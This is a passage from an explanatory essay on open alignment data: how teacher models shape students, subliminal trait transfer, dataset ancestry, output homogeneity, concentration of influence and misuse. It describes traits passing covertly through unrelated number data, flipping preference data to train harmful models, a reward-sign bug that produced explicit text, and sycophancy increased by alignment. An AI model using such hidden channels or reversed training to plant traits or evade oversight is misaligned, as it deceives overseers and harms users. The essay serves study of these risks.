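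Many models therefore wrote the answers, but GPT-4 alone judged them. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) tested whether the answers or the judgments mattered more, using three training sets of 10,000 prompts each, with answers from only the strongest, the middling or the weakest models in the pool. The three sets gave similar results, which suggests that GPT-4's choices mattered more than the quality of the answers.

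Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023), in *Zephyr*, showed how easily a developer could pass these choices on to a new model. They fine-tuned Mistral 7B, an open-weight base model, on about 200,000 conversations written by GPT-3.5. They then trained it with DPO on UltraFeedback, turning GPT-4's scores into pairs of answers as Ai2 later did for Tülu 3. They collected no human labels, and a typical training run took two to four hours on 16 GPUs.

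Zephyr scored 7.34 out of 10 on MT-Bench, a test of conversation. Meta's Llama 2 Chat, which has 70 billion parameters and was trained with a great deal of human feedback, scored 6.86. But GPT-4 also grades MT-Bench, so the test partly measured how well Zephyr had learned GPT-4's preferences.

Some traits that a student model inherits are easy to see. An early version of Zephyr tended to begin answers with phrases such as "I don't have personal experiences", even when someone asked how to clean a car. Tunstall and colleagues searched the GPT-3.5 conversations for such phrases and removed them. A judge model's preference about how much legal advice to give a tenant, for example, is harder to search for.

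However, training a model on another model's judgments doesn't produce a copy of it. In PRISM, Zephyr did well on controversial subjects, while OpenAI's GPT models did worse than usual. This may be because Zephyr's developers trained it for helpfulness but not safety, and PRISM's participants disliked refusals.

Both releases are now old, but their approach is still in use. Ai2 had GPT-4o rate answers on the same four criteria for Tülu 3, and *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026), a successor to the original dataset, also uses them with a language model as judge. The people who wrote the criteria in 2023 therefore gained some influence over standards.

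UltraFeedback includes the separate scores, so a developer can weight the criteria differently. Suppose GPT-4 gave Answer A, which explains notice periods to the tenant, 5 for instruction-following, 4 for truthfulness, 4 for honesty and 5 for helpfulness. Suppose it gave Answer B, the referral, 4, 5, 5 and 3 in the same order. A has the higher overall average, at 4.5 against 4.25. A developer that counted only truthfulness and honesty would choose B, which averages 5 on those criteria against A's 4, but would still be relying on GPT-4's opinion of what is truthful.

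### Nemotron's many teachers

Developers now often draw on several models at once. Nvidia's *Nemotron 3 Nano Omni* (2026) describes a model with 30 billion parameters that can take in text, images, video and sound. Its supervised fine-tuning used about 434 million examples, counting repeats, in seven stages. In the stage that taught the model to interpret images, which had 86 million examples and almost half of all the tokens, Nvidia used outside models for several jobs:

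- Alibaba's Qwen3-VL relabelled examples that had poor labels.
- Qwen3-VL, Qwen3.5 and Kimi-K2.5 wrote out reasoning for the model to imitate.
- Qwen models, OpenAI's gpt-oss and DeepSeek-OCR helped to write new questions and answers about images and documents.

For some of the audio data, a Qwen model described each recording and gpt-oss turned the descriptions into questions and answers. A mistake or habit in the first model's descriptions could therefore pass through the second into Nemotron. The Decoder's *With Nemotron 3 Nano Omni, Nvidia reveals what really goes into a modern multimodal model* adds that Nvidia used GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Flash Preview to filter data. It notes that training on other companies' models is common, though developers dispute when it is acceptable and few disclose it this openly.

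Much of this material is about what a chart or recording contains, so it probably carries fewer values than UltraFeedback's scores. The reasoning examples are more likely to affect how Nemotron approaches a problem. Using several teachers may keep a model from taking on the habits of just one. But if other developers use Qwen and gpt-oss in the same way, their models will have the same mixture of influences.

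Nvidia released part of the data, including a new collection of about 6.9 million image examples. Outsiders can inspect those, but for most of the rest they have only Nvidia's description of which models did what.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Removing visible signs of a teacher may not be enough. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud and colleagues reported that a model could pick up a trait from data that had nothing to do with it. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the procedure:

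1. Tell a teacher model that it loves cats, then ask it to continue sequences of three-digit numbers.
2. Throw out any reply that contains anything except numbers and separators.
3. Fine-tune a student model on the remaining numbers, without mentioning cats.
4. Ask the student for its favourite animal.

When a student model was trained on numbers generated by a teacher model that favoured cats, it often named the cat as its own favourite animal. Cloud and colleagues found this kind of transfer with GPT-4o, models in the GPT-4.1 class and a small Qwen model, but transfer through numbers largely required the teacher and student to share a base model.

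*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) summarises the theory behind this condition, which is that a student with the same starting weights moves in the teacher's direction when it imitates the teacher's outputs. In a simplified version, both models start with weights θ, and a small change δ gives the teacher its love of cats. On an unrelated prompt, that change alters the teacher's output by about Jδ, where J is a table of how much each part of the output responds to each weight. If the student takes one small training step to reduce the squared difference between its output and the teacher's, its weights change by

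η Jᵀ J δ,

where η is the size of the step and Jᵀ is J with its rows and columns swapped. To see whether the student has moved towards the teacher, multiply this change by δ, weight by weight, and add up the results. The total is η|Jδ|², which can't be negative. So the step never takes the student away from the teacher's change, and usually takes it closer, whatever the prompt was about. A student from another family has a different J, and its step need not line up with δ at all.

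The effect is fragile in practice. Nief and colleagues found it only when they used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, and it disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the system prompt. In one test with a preference for wolves, a Qwen student named the wolf in 9 percent of its answers before training. After training, it did so in 50 percent of answers with the same system prompt as in training, but in only 13 percent with no system prompt. The theory covers a single small training step, so it doesn't guarantee that a trait will survive a full training run.

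Later experiments have also weakened the claim that subliminal learning requires a shared base model. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) describes a Qwen student and a Llama student trained on the same million number sequences from a Qwen teacher that preferred cats. The Qwen student named cats in 57 to 80 percent of its answers, while the Llama student's rate rose from none in 1,000 to a few percent. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports no transfer between OLMo and Qwen in either direction. But *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* found some transfer between base models with different starting weights, training text and architectures, and other researchers have passed preferences between model families through filtered ordinary text.

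Skills can also pass this way. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a Qwen teacher that had learned to count letters answered ordinary instructions. After training on those answers, a student with the same base improved at counting letters by 16.8 percentage points, and by 32.5 points in a stronger version of the experiment. A student based on Nvidia's Nemotron didn't improve.

Hidden transfer is therefore most likely when a group trains a Qwen model on text that another Qwen model wrote. This is common because Qwen is a popular base. It's a smaller concern for Nemotron, which has a different base from its teachers. Opinions and habits visible in the text can pass to any student, as GPT-3.5's stock phrases passed to a Mistral model.

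### The ancestry of 83 datasets

A developer may use a model's outputs without knowing it, because datasets often contain older datasets. *Tracing the Roots* (Li, Shang and colleagues, April 2026) traced the ancestry of 83 prominent post-training datasets, chosen for their downloads, likes and citations. AI agents read the documentation, papers and blog posts about each dataset, listed its sources, and then did the same for those sources. People checked the uncertain links. The resulting family tree has 430 datasets and 971 links.

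Some datasets are built from earlier ones through long chains. The fine-tuning data for Tülu 3 draws directly on 18 datasets, and its longest chain has eight steps. In mathematics, developers often reuse two old collections of problems, MATH, which 19 later datasets use directly, and GSM8K, which 14 use directly. General datasets have shorter chains and usually combine material from many sources.

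Li and colleagues also counted root sources, which are not derived from any earlier dataset. In the general domain, the number of new root sources fell from 41 in 2024 to 5 in 2025. The researchers see this as a sign that the field has collected most of the broad material it needs. The real drop was probably smaller, because a root source enters the tree only when a prominent dataset uses it, and prominent datasets had little time to use those released in 2025.

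Despite the many links between the datasets, only 17 of the 83 had a duplication rate above 1 percent. The highest rate was 46 percent, in open-instruct-v1, because its makers included an older dataset both directly and as part of another one, Alpaca. But Li and colleagues counted two examples as duplicates only if the instruction, input and answer all matched exactly. They would not have counted a question that someone had reworded or answered again with a newer model, although it could teach much the same thing.

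They found leaked test questions in 19 datasets. For example, Caco-1.3M contains 38 percent of the Omni-MATH test because its makers used two other datasets that already contained 79 and 58 percent of it.

UltraFeedback contains 811 of the 817 questions in TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods. Cui and colleagues included them on purpose, to teach truthfulness. Tunstall and colleagues trained Zephyr on UltraFeedback, then used TruthfulQA as one of four standard tests of the model. It was the only one on which Zephyr beat Llama 2 Chat 70B, by 57.4 to 44.9. The overlap may not explain much of that lead, since Mistral's own tuned version of the same base model scored 56.3, but it means that Zephyr's score was not independent evidence of truthfulness.

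The same problem affects comparisons between models. Suppose the housing charity asks three open models whether two weeks' notice is legal, and all three say no. Their agreement is reassuring if their developers worked independently, but if all three learned from GPT-4's scores, it is closer to one piece of evidence than three. The family tree can help the charity tell which is the case, but Li and colleagues couldn't trace sources that a dataset's makers had left out of the documentation. The tree also can't show how much a shared ancestor affects a finished model.

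### How similar are the answers?

The best-known evidence that models have become alike comes from a 2025 study by Jiang, Chai and colleagues. *Artificial Hivemind* measures homogeneity, the degree to which different models give the same or similar answers. The researchers collected about 26,000 open-ended requests that people had sent to ChatGPT, such as requests for a slogan or a story idea. They gave 100 of these to more than 70 open and closed models and collected 50 answers to each one from every model, using settings that encourage variety.

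To compare answers, they used a model that turns a text into a list of numbers called an embedding. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The similarity of two lists a and b is

cos(a, b) = a · b / (|a| |b|),

which is 1 when they point in the same direction and about 0 when they are unrelated. In 79 percent of cases, one model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models were nearly as close, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, from rival companies in different countries, scored 0.81, and their descriptions of an iPhone case shared whole phrases, such as "Elevate your iPhone with our". Jiang and colleagues suggested shared data or training on other models' outputs as possible causes but didn't test either.

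A similarity of 0.8 is hard to interpret. As a reference point, Jiang and colleagues used answers to unrelated requests, which scored between 0.1 and 0.2. But any two replies to the tenant would discuss notice periods and landlords, so they would look similar even if they gave opposite advice.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, therefore looked at pairs of answers that gave different ideas in response to the same request. Half of these pairs scored above about 0.7, and 20 to 32 percent scored above 0.8. So the lower averages between models in the original study are about what one would expect from answers with different ideas. Some of the effect remained, since Jiang and colleagues' pairs scored above 0.8 two to three times as often.

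Schaeffer and colleagues also showed that the original study's main example was unusually favourable to the study's conclusion. When Jiang and colleagues asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, most of the answers compared it to a river. Schaeffer and colleagues tried 12 subjects, and the answers about time were among the least varied.

*The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026) compares models with people, which neither earlier study did, using 23 models and 13 languages. In every language except Basque, answers from different models were more alike than answers from different people. The average similarity was 0.86 for repeated answers from one model and 0.75 for answers from different models, so switching models adds some variety. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) finds that models differ much more in wording than in meaning, so consulting several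 assistants may vary the prose more than the ideas.

### Shared mistakes

Models that make similar mistakes can do more harm than models that use similar metaphors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models picked the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong.

| Source of the answers | Models | Agreement when both were wrong | Agreement expected by chance |
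|---|---|---|---|
| Helm, a Stanford leaderboard | 71 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face's leaderboard | 349 | 42% | 13% |

The chance figures assume that every wrong answer is equally likely to be chosen, which is rarely true. Two students who had never met would also pick the same wrong answer to a trick question. Kim and colleagues had no human answers for comparison, so the table can't show how much of the agreement is specific to language models.

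Their comparison between models is more informative. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, models from the same company agreed about 7 percentage points more often, and models with the same architecture agreed 8 points more often. But unrelated models still agreed about 40 percent of the time, and more accurate models agreed more, even when they came from different companies. On Helm, a Google model and a Writer model gave the same answer to 99.9 percent of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them. Fuller disclosure of training data might help researchers explain such cases.

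Kim and colleagues also simulated 20 employers who each interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If the employers chose independently, only 0.3 percent of applicants would get no interview (0.75²⁰ ≈ 0.003). When each employer used a randomly chosen language model to rank applicants, about 20 percent got no interview. Kapoor and colleagues hoped openness would reduce this kind of monoculture, but in the simulation it persisted even with several models in use.

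### Is shared alignment data the cause?

Similarity among closed models is hard to blame on open datasets. Schaeffer and colleagues tested 15 models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, and 80.5 percent of their metaphors compared time to a river. These companies compete with one another and, as far as outsiders know, don't share preference data. But they all pretrain on huge amounts of public text, which includes centuries of writing that compares time to a river.

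Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, looked for the training stage at which a model's answers become alike. In the Tülu 3 and Olmo 3 models, a model's answers to the same request were already very similar after supervised fine-tuning, and later stages made them only slightly more so. The fine-tuning data may have made the answers similar, or it may have revealed a tendency the base model already had.

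Fortier and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama base model on about 1,000 examples. Thirty of these were metaphors, but none was about the five subjects they later tested, such as time and nostalgia. The model still settled on a usual comparison for most of those subjects. They then added one metaphor for each subject. When the metaphor matched the model's usual comparison, the model used it in 48 to 92 percent of its answers. When the metaphor was unlikely, such as a sandwich for time, the model did not adopt it and in most cases kept its earlier comparison. Base models without fine-tuning also converged on usual comparisons when the prompt led them to answer like an assistant.

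Fortier and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning data can reveal and strengthen a shared tendency but can't introduce one. Their own results suggest this is too strong. The model learned the unlikely metaphor for time from five to seven copies, which made up less than 1 percent of the training set. A popular dataset could easily repeat a teacher's favourite phrase that often.

Other evidence suggests that post-training plays a larger part. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) compares three versions of Olmo 3 that share a base but have different post-training data. The same training method reduced output variety by different amounts depending on the data. Models trained to reason at length lost more variety during supervised fine-tuning, and ordinary assistants lost more during preference training.

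Some shared faults also barely exist before alignment. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) examines cases in which a model changes its answer because of an irrelevant cue, such as a user suggesting a different answer. Four of the five base models did this only 0.2 to 4 percent as often as their aligned versions. But the increase could come from shared methods as easily as from shared data.

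In the closest test of shared data, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026, *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*) trained reward models from a Llama and a Gemma model with the same preference data and settings. They then had each reward model score every word in its vocabulary as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Llama-based reward models tended to favour words about achievement and independence, such as "freedom", while Gemma-based ones favoured words about relationships, such as "love".

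Training on the same data brought the two reward models closer. With about 77,000 pairs, the gap narrowed during the first third of training and then stopped narrowing. Largely removing it took roughly 100,000 pairs or more, and even that didn't close the gap between a Qwen-based reward model and the other two. So shared preference data makes models more alike, but differences from earlier training can remain. The starting models had already been through Meta's and Google's post-training, but Christian and colleagues found the same difference in the versions that had only been pretrained.

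### The missing experiment

To isolate the effect of shared alignment data, researchers would need to vary the base models and the data separately. They could take several base models with different pretraining text and train each one, by the same method, on several datasets with the same prompts but independently made answers and judgments. They would then compare the finished models' answers to new open-ended requests. With invented numbers, the average similarities might look like this:

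| | Same alignment data | Different alignment data |
|---|---|---|
| Same base model | not needed | 0.81 |
| Different base models | 0.78 | 0.75 |

In this example, sharing alignment data adds 0.03 (0.78 − 0.75) and sharing a base model adds 0.06 (0.81 − 0.75). The remaining 0.75 would include the effects of the common method, overlapping pretraining text and the requests themselves. Having a group of people answer the same requests would help separate the effect of the requests from the other two.

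No published study seems to have done this for open-ended answers. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) has the closest design. Its researchers took two base models, fine-tuned each on its own instruction data and on the other's, and measured 32 cognitive biases. They concluded that the biases come mainly from pretraining and that fine-tuning modifies them. But the study swapped data between only two models, and a bias in judgment differs from a preference for river metaphors or cautious legal advice.

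The full experiment wouldn't require a large laboratory. The final runs for an 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model cost less than $2,000 in computing, so training each of three base models on each of three datasets would cost under $18,000. Making the datasets independent would be harder, since their makers couldn't all use GPT-4o as the judge.

Finding independent base models may be even harder. Alibaba used earlier aligned Qwen models to filter the pretraining text for Qwen2.5 and to write some of it, so an assistant's judgments influenced even that "base" model. Web text collected since 2022 also includes chatbot answers. Researchers would do best with fully open models such as Olmo 3, whose pretraining data they can search.

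### Using open data to increase variety

Li and colleagues used their family tree to build a more varied dataset. They went back to the root sources, kept 31 that suited post-training, and removed near-duplicates, which left 570,000 instructions. They measured variety with the Vendi score,

V = exp(−Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ),

where the λᵢ are shares that add up to 1, calculated from how similar the instructions are to one another. The score is roughly the number of different kinds of instruction. Four unrelated kinds in equal numbers would score 4, but if one of them made up 97 percent of the set and the others 1 percent each, the score would be only about 1.2.

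The new dataset scored 452, compared with 438 for OpenHermes-2.5, a popular general collection, and 376 for the Tülu 3 fine-tuning data, which has 939,000 examples. The lead over OpenHermes is small, and Li and colleagues compared only the instructions, not models trained on them. If a developer had one model write all the answers, they might express a narrow range of opinions even though the questions were varied.

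Jiang and colleagues also released a more varied set of 31,250 human judgments, with the accompanying requests. Twenty-five people rated each item, so the dataset shows where people disagree, as Meta's Community Alignment does. The researchers found that reward models and language-model judges matched human ratings less well on answers that divided people.

Users can get some variety without retraining the model. Schaeffer and colleagues found that changing the prompt reliably made models' answers more varied. This helps someone who wants ten ideas for a story more than it helps a tenant who asks one question and doesn't know that the assistant could have given different advice.

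To change that default answer, the housing charity could take the legal questions and the original models' answers from UltraFeedback, and have its own advisers replace GPT-4's scores. The advisers would probably have to write some answers too, since Zhang and colleagues' experiments with PRISM suggest that even answers from many models can be too alike for a model to learn different values from them.

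## Has influence over models become less concentrated?

Influence over downloadable models became less concentrated between 2021 and 2024, then began to concentrate in a few Chinese companies. American models, most of them closed, still lead among the general public. Open alignment data probably had little to do with either change, because the models that gained most were released with downloadable weights but little of their training data.

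### The Herfindahl-Hirschman index

Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which is the sum of the squared market shares:

H = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ².

If four companies have shares of 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent, H = 0.16 + 0.09 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.30. A monopoly scores 1, and a market of many tiny companies scores close to 0. Dividing 1 by H gives the number of equal-sized companies that would produce the same score, here about 3.3.

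Squaring gives the largest shares most of the weight, so the company with 40 percent accounts for more than half of the 0.30. The result also depends on which companies count as separate. If the companies with 30 and 20 percent merged, the index would rise by 2 × 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.12, to 0.42. This matters for AI because one company may train a model that another adapts and several others run for their customers.

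### Five years of downloads

*Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) calculated the index from Hugging Face's internal download records, which run from June 2020 to August 2025 and cover 851,000 models and 2.2 billion downloads.

Raw download counts would have been misleading, because software often downloads models automatically. For example, the developers' tests of vLLM, a program for running language models, download OPT-125M, an old model that hardly anyone uses. Longpre and colleagues counted at most one download per user per model per day and dropped models with fewer than 200 downloads. This removed more than half of the models but only 2.4 percent of the downloads. For trends over time, they also ignored models more than a year old and credited downloads of an adapted model to the developer of the original, so a fine-tuned Llama counted as Meta's.

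Before late 2022, Google, Meta and OpenAI together had 40 to 60 percent of downloads, and American organisations had over 60 percent. The paper gives the 2021 index as around 0.3 for countries and 0.6 for developers, but these figures look swapped. The index cannot exceed the largest share, so a value of 0.6 for developers would require one developer to have had at least 60 percent of downloads, which is unlikely when the top three together had 40 to 60 percent.

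The image generator Stable Diffusion, released in 2022, let many more people develop models. Thousands of them used its weights to make versions in particular artistic styles. The share of downloads going to developers outside the top 20 rose from about 20 percent to more than half, and the index fell.

Concentration started to rise again in 2025. Among models created in the year to August 2025, DeepSeek had 9.6 percent of downloads and Qwen 4.6 percent. Chinese organisations overtook American ones for the first time, by 17.1 to 15.8 percent. Both national shares are low because downloads seem to be credited to whoever uploaded the model, and more than half were of models uploaded by individuals and online groups with no recorded home country.

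The uploader lmstudio-community had the most downloads that year, with 16.4 percent, well ahead of DeepSeek. It is one of a new kind of group that repackages other developers' models, mainly by storing the weights less precisely so that they fit on an ordinary computer. Three such groups together had over 22 percent of downloads. They affect which models people can easily run, but change the models' behaviour little. To take an extreme case, if everything lmstudio-community uploaded were a repackaged Qwen model, crediting those downloads to Alibaba would raise Qwen's share from 4.6 to 21 percent.

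### Open weights without open data

Longpre and colleagues also had annotators examine 2,875 of the most popular models, which account for about half of all downloads. Models with publicly available training data received 79.3 percent of these downloads in 2022 and 39 percent in 2025 (39.8 percent in the paper's detailed figures).

| Share of downloads | 2022 and earlier | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
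| Models from companies | 69.2% | 44.9% | 41.7% | 37.0% |
| Models from unaffiliated users | 16.5% | 34.0% | 39.6% | 38.7% |
| Models from universities and non-profits | 14.3% | 13.2% | 14.9% | 14.6% |
| Models with available training data | 79.3% | 58.5% | 53.5% | 39.8% |

Open weights seem to have done more than open data to spread influence. The share with open data fell fastest between 2022 and 2023, just as companies were losing the most ground to individuals. If open data had driven the change, its share would probably have risen as influence spread. Someone who adapted Stable Diffusion to a new style needed its weights and some pictures, but not the data behind the original. DeepSeek and Qwen later became popular without publishing their training data. Universities and non-profits, which produced fully open models such as Olmo 3, gained little influence.

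A correlation can't settle this, partly because the kinds of model that people download changed at the same time. Before 2023, models such as Google's BERT, which help software sort or search text but can't hold a conversation, made up three-quarters of downloads. By 2025 their share had fallen to 23 percent, while that of image generators had risen from almost nothing to 23 percent. Much of the fall in open data may reflect this switch, rather than makers of any one kind of model becoming more secretive.

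The way the annotators labelled adapted models also exaggerates the fall. According to a later version of *Economies of Open Intelligence*, they judged such a model only on the data added during the adaptation. A repackaged copy of BERT, whose training data is public, would count as "not disclosed" because nobody had added any data. Models stored at lower precision rose from zero to 12.2 percent of downloads. If the annotators labelled all of these "not disclosed", leaving them out would raise the 2025 figure from 39.8 to about 45 percent (39.8 / 0.878), which is still far below 79.3.

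Open data may also have helped at an earlier step that the table doesn't capture. Stable Diffusion's developers trained it on LAION's public collection of image links and captions, so people who adapted the weights benefited indirectly from open data.

Finally, little of this concerns alignment data. In 2025, models with instruction fine-tuning made up only 6.5 percent of the downloads, and models trained by reinforcement learning from feedback made up 4.1 percent. A better test would be whether more people build on a model once its developer releases the post-training data, some months after the weights. K2 Horizon could provide such a test if IFM publishes the data it has promised.

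### What download counts miss

The study counts downloads, so it leaves out closed models such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Longpre and colleagues cite November 2025 research by Frank Nagle and Daniel Yue, which found that closed models had about 80 percent of use and 95 percent of revenue. Download counts can also understate the use of open models, because a company might download the weights once and serve millions of customers.

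Download counts also miss influence that passes through data and methods. Under Longpre and colleagues' method, every download of Zephyr counts towards Mistral, which made its base model, and none towards OpenAI, whose GPT-4 supplied the judgments used to train it. A company that applies the training method in *DeepSeek-R1* to its own base model adds nothing to DeepSeek's total. Hugging Face's *The Future of the Global Open-Source AI Ecosystem* says that the techniques Chinese laboratories publish have informed other AI organisations, but nobody seems to have measured how much.

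### The open share of use in 2026

The most detailed public figures on use come from OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to models from many companies. The investor Tunguz calculated from a 2026 snapshot that open-weight models handled 69.1 percent of the tokens there that could be classed as open or closed. In the week to 3 December, models from Chinese laboratories produced 73 percent of all tokens on the service and those from American ones 19 percent, according to UA.News' *Amazon unveils open-weight AI model, Nvidia to expand model lineup*, which retells a CNBC report.

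A single model probably handled more than a third of OpenRouter's traffic in one week in late November. DonanımHaber's *Yapay zekâ pazarında Çin rüzgarı sürüyor* reports that the latest version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash processed 100 trillion tokens that week, more than the next nine models combined. OpenRouter's total for the previous week was 210 trillion, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter*. A year earlier, *State of AI* (Aubakirova and Midha, 2025) analysed about 100 trillion tokens for its entire study of the platform.

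Newcomers can find users on OpenRouter too, but on a much smaller scale. The Decoder reports that a preview of Arcee AI's open-weight model processed 3.37 trillion tokens in its first two months. DeepSeek's model processed as many in under six hours in November, though traffic on the platform had grown considerably by then.

Price explains much of DeepSeek's lead. The Dong-Ilbo's *Chinese AI firms challenge U.S. rivals on price* (2026) reported that DeepSeek charged as little as 15 cents per million input tokens in October, compared with $4 for Claude Opus 5.5. In July, Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reported that companies were already moving from expensive American models to cheaper Chinese ones. Low prices also make token counts a poor guide to economic importance. Between January and November 2026, paid tokens on OpenRouter grew 44-fold while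 spending grew only 7.6-fold.

OpenRouter is also a small and unusual part of the market. TBPN Digest's *Chinese open-source models dominate OpenRouter charts* (2026) puts it at 1 to 2 percent of the world's token volume, without giving a source. Longpre and colleagues decided against using OpenRouter's figures because they favour models that developers can't easily get elsewhere. A company that uses only Claude, for example, has little reason to go through OpenRouter.

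The general public mostly uses American models. UA.News cites an analysis by the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, which found that American models had 81 percent of AI app downloads in the third quarter of 2026. In August 2025 they had more than 90 percent of the traffic to American and Chinese AI websites. These figures make it unlikely that open models handle anything close to 69 percent of all use. They don't show a decline in the American share, because one measures downloads and the other measures website traffic.

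### The base models that people build on

A developer's choice of base model matters because later training may not remove all of the base's values and habits. In *The ATOM Report*, Lambert and Brand (2026) tracked about 1,500 language models and counted the new derivatives (fine-tuned or otherwise adapted versions) posted on Hugging Face each month, excluding copies that had only been repackaged to run on a personal computer.

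| Month | Leading base family | Its share of new derivatives | Possible range of the index |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | Mistral | 57% | 0.32 to 0.57 |
| August 2024 | Meta's Llama | 44% | 0.19 to 0.44 |
| February 2026 | Alibaba's Qwen | 69% | 0.48 to 0.69 |

The ranges in the last column follow from the leader's share alone, because the index is at least the square of that share and at most the share itself. The ranges for August 2024 and February 2026 don't overlap, so the choice of base models became more concentrated between those months. February may have been a peak, since Alibaba released Qwen3.5 that month. From May 2025 to March 2026, Qwen's share was at least 40 percent, while Llama and Google's Gemma had about 10 percent each.

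By August 2026 Hugging Face had counted 151,448 derivatives of Qwen models, according to Constellation Research. Google's models had 82,506, and Meta's had fewer than 60,000. Fortune (2026) reports that Alibaba claims more than 300,000 for Qwen. Alibaba probably counts derivatives more generously. The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026) reports that American companies built most of their open releases above 100 billion parameters on Chinese models. It attributes Qwen's popularity to frequent releases, a wide choice of sizes and a permissive licence.

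Fully open models have been adopted much less widely. Ai2's models gained 14.8 million downloads between August 2025 and late March 2026, while Qwen's had 153.6 million in February alone. Olmo 3 is a much better choice for a group that wants to inspect or change the original alignment data, but most groups seem to have other priorities.

### Does a move from American to Chinese companies count as dispersal?

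The answer depends partly on whether Chinese companies count as independent of one another. Between 5 and 11 October 2026, DeepSeek had 24.5 percent of requests on OpenRouter, OpenAI 18.6 percent, Google 17.8 percent, Zhipu AI 13.4 percent and Qwen 5.4 percent. The Dong-A Ilbo also gives combined shares of about 48 percent for the Chinese companies and 40.3 percent for OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, which leaves Anthropic with 3.9 percent. The index can be calculated from these figures in three ways, but only to within a small range, because the other companies' shares are unknown.

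| Who counts as one company | Index |
|---|---|
| Each company on its own | 0.15 to 0.16 |
| All the Chinese companies together | 0.30 to 0.31 |
| All the Chinese companies together, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic together | 0.39 to 0.41 |

One reason to call this dispersal is that the top row is equivalent to six or seven equal-sized companies. They compete hard, and Tunguz shows that the lead among open models has passed from DeepSeek to MiniMax and Kimi and then to others. Open weights also let companies other than the developer run a model. More than 40 providers offer DeepSeek V4.1 Flash through OpenRouter, so a customer who distrusts DeepSeek can use its model without sending it any data. Hugging Face (2026) adds that governments can adapt open-weight models to local data and laws and run them on their own hardware. A dominant position can also attract rivals. When Amazon released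 its open-weight model Ergo in December, one of its vice presidents said it was filling a gap in the American market, according to Khaleej Times' *Amazon joins frontier AI race with surprise launch* (2026).

The argument that influence has not become less concentrated relies on the second row. Chinese developers compete for customers, but they all have the same regulators and must follow the same rule about "core socialist values". On a question about Taiwan, for example, seven Chinese companies may offer little more choice than one. Influence has not spread widely within China either. Interconnects' *8 plots that explain the state of open models* finds that Qwen and, to a lesser extent, DeepSeek dominate adoption, while newer laboratories such as Z.ai and MiniMax have a limited following. This fits the objection by Widder and colleagues that most open development only modifies what a few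 large companies have built.

The first view is somewhat more convincing when open and closed models are considered together. People who once had to choose among a few American companies now have good alternatives from a second country, and no single government can set the rules for all of them. But the second view is right about who decides how models behave, since a tenant has no more say in Alibaba's labelling instructions than in OpenAI's and can't read either company's current ones.

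Groups with some technical skill, such as the housing charity, have gained more, because they can retrain their own copy of a Qwen model. Alibaba can't take that copy back, but it will soon be out of date. Hugging Face reports that engagement with an open model lasts about six weeks on average, so a group that builds on Qwen still depends on Alibaba to keep releasing new models.

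## What misuse does publication make easier?

Most published alignment data probably makes misuse only slightly easier, because people who want a harmful assistant have simpler ways to get one. Tasks that train a model for hazardous work such as hacking are the main exception, since a shortage of them has held open developers back. Shared datasets also give attackers a way to tamper with other people's models, although publication lets more people look for the tampering.

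### Can alignment data do harm?

Bai and colleagues seemed to take two positions on misuse. They agreed that language models can do harm, but wrote that "it seems that no such argument can be made for alignment data". In their next section, they worried that others could use the same training methods for censorship, fraud and misinformation. They also noted that anyone who can train a model to be harmless can "flip the sign" and train a harmful one.

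Preference data is easy to reverse. Flipping the signs of the two scores in the tenant example cuts Answer A's chance of winning from 82 percent to 18 percent. The same comparisons can therefore train a model towards a goal or its opposite, without new judgments. Anthropic had to reverse its workers' choices on the harmlessness task to get a harmless assistant.

Bai and colleagues cited a case in which researchers had reversed the sign by accident. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) describes how a team at OpenAI used human ratings to train GPT-2 to continue text in a positive tone. A change to the code flipped the sign of the reward. This would usually have produced nonsense, but the same bug also flipped the penalty for drifting from the original model, so training still favoured natural language. In the notation used earlier, the model was in effect learning to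 maximise

−r(x, y) − β ln[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)].

Labellers had instructions to give sexually explicit text very low ratings. The bug gave the lowest-rated text the highest rewards, and the model soon wrote only explicit text, even when the opening was innocent. The researchers were asleep and noticed only when training had finished. They later suggested giving labellers a way to stop training, like the cord any worker on a Toyota production line can pull to stop the line.

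The two statements are consistent only if all the danger lies in the model and the training method, and none in the data. That is hard to accept, because a reversed training run uses the comparisons directly. It would be more accurate to say that the data adds little danger, because there are easier ways to make a harmful assistant. One is to leave out the harmlessness data, since Bai and colleagues found that their models trained only for helpfulness were much easier to misuse. Maiya and colleagues later gave small models a malevolent character without any human labels.

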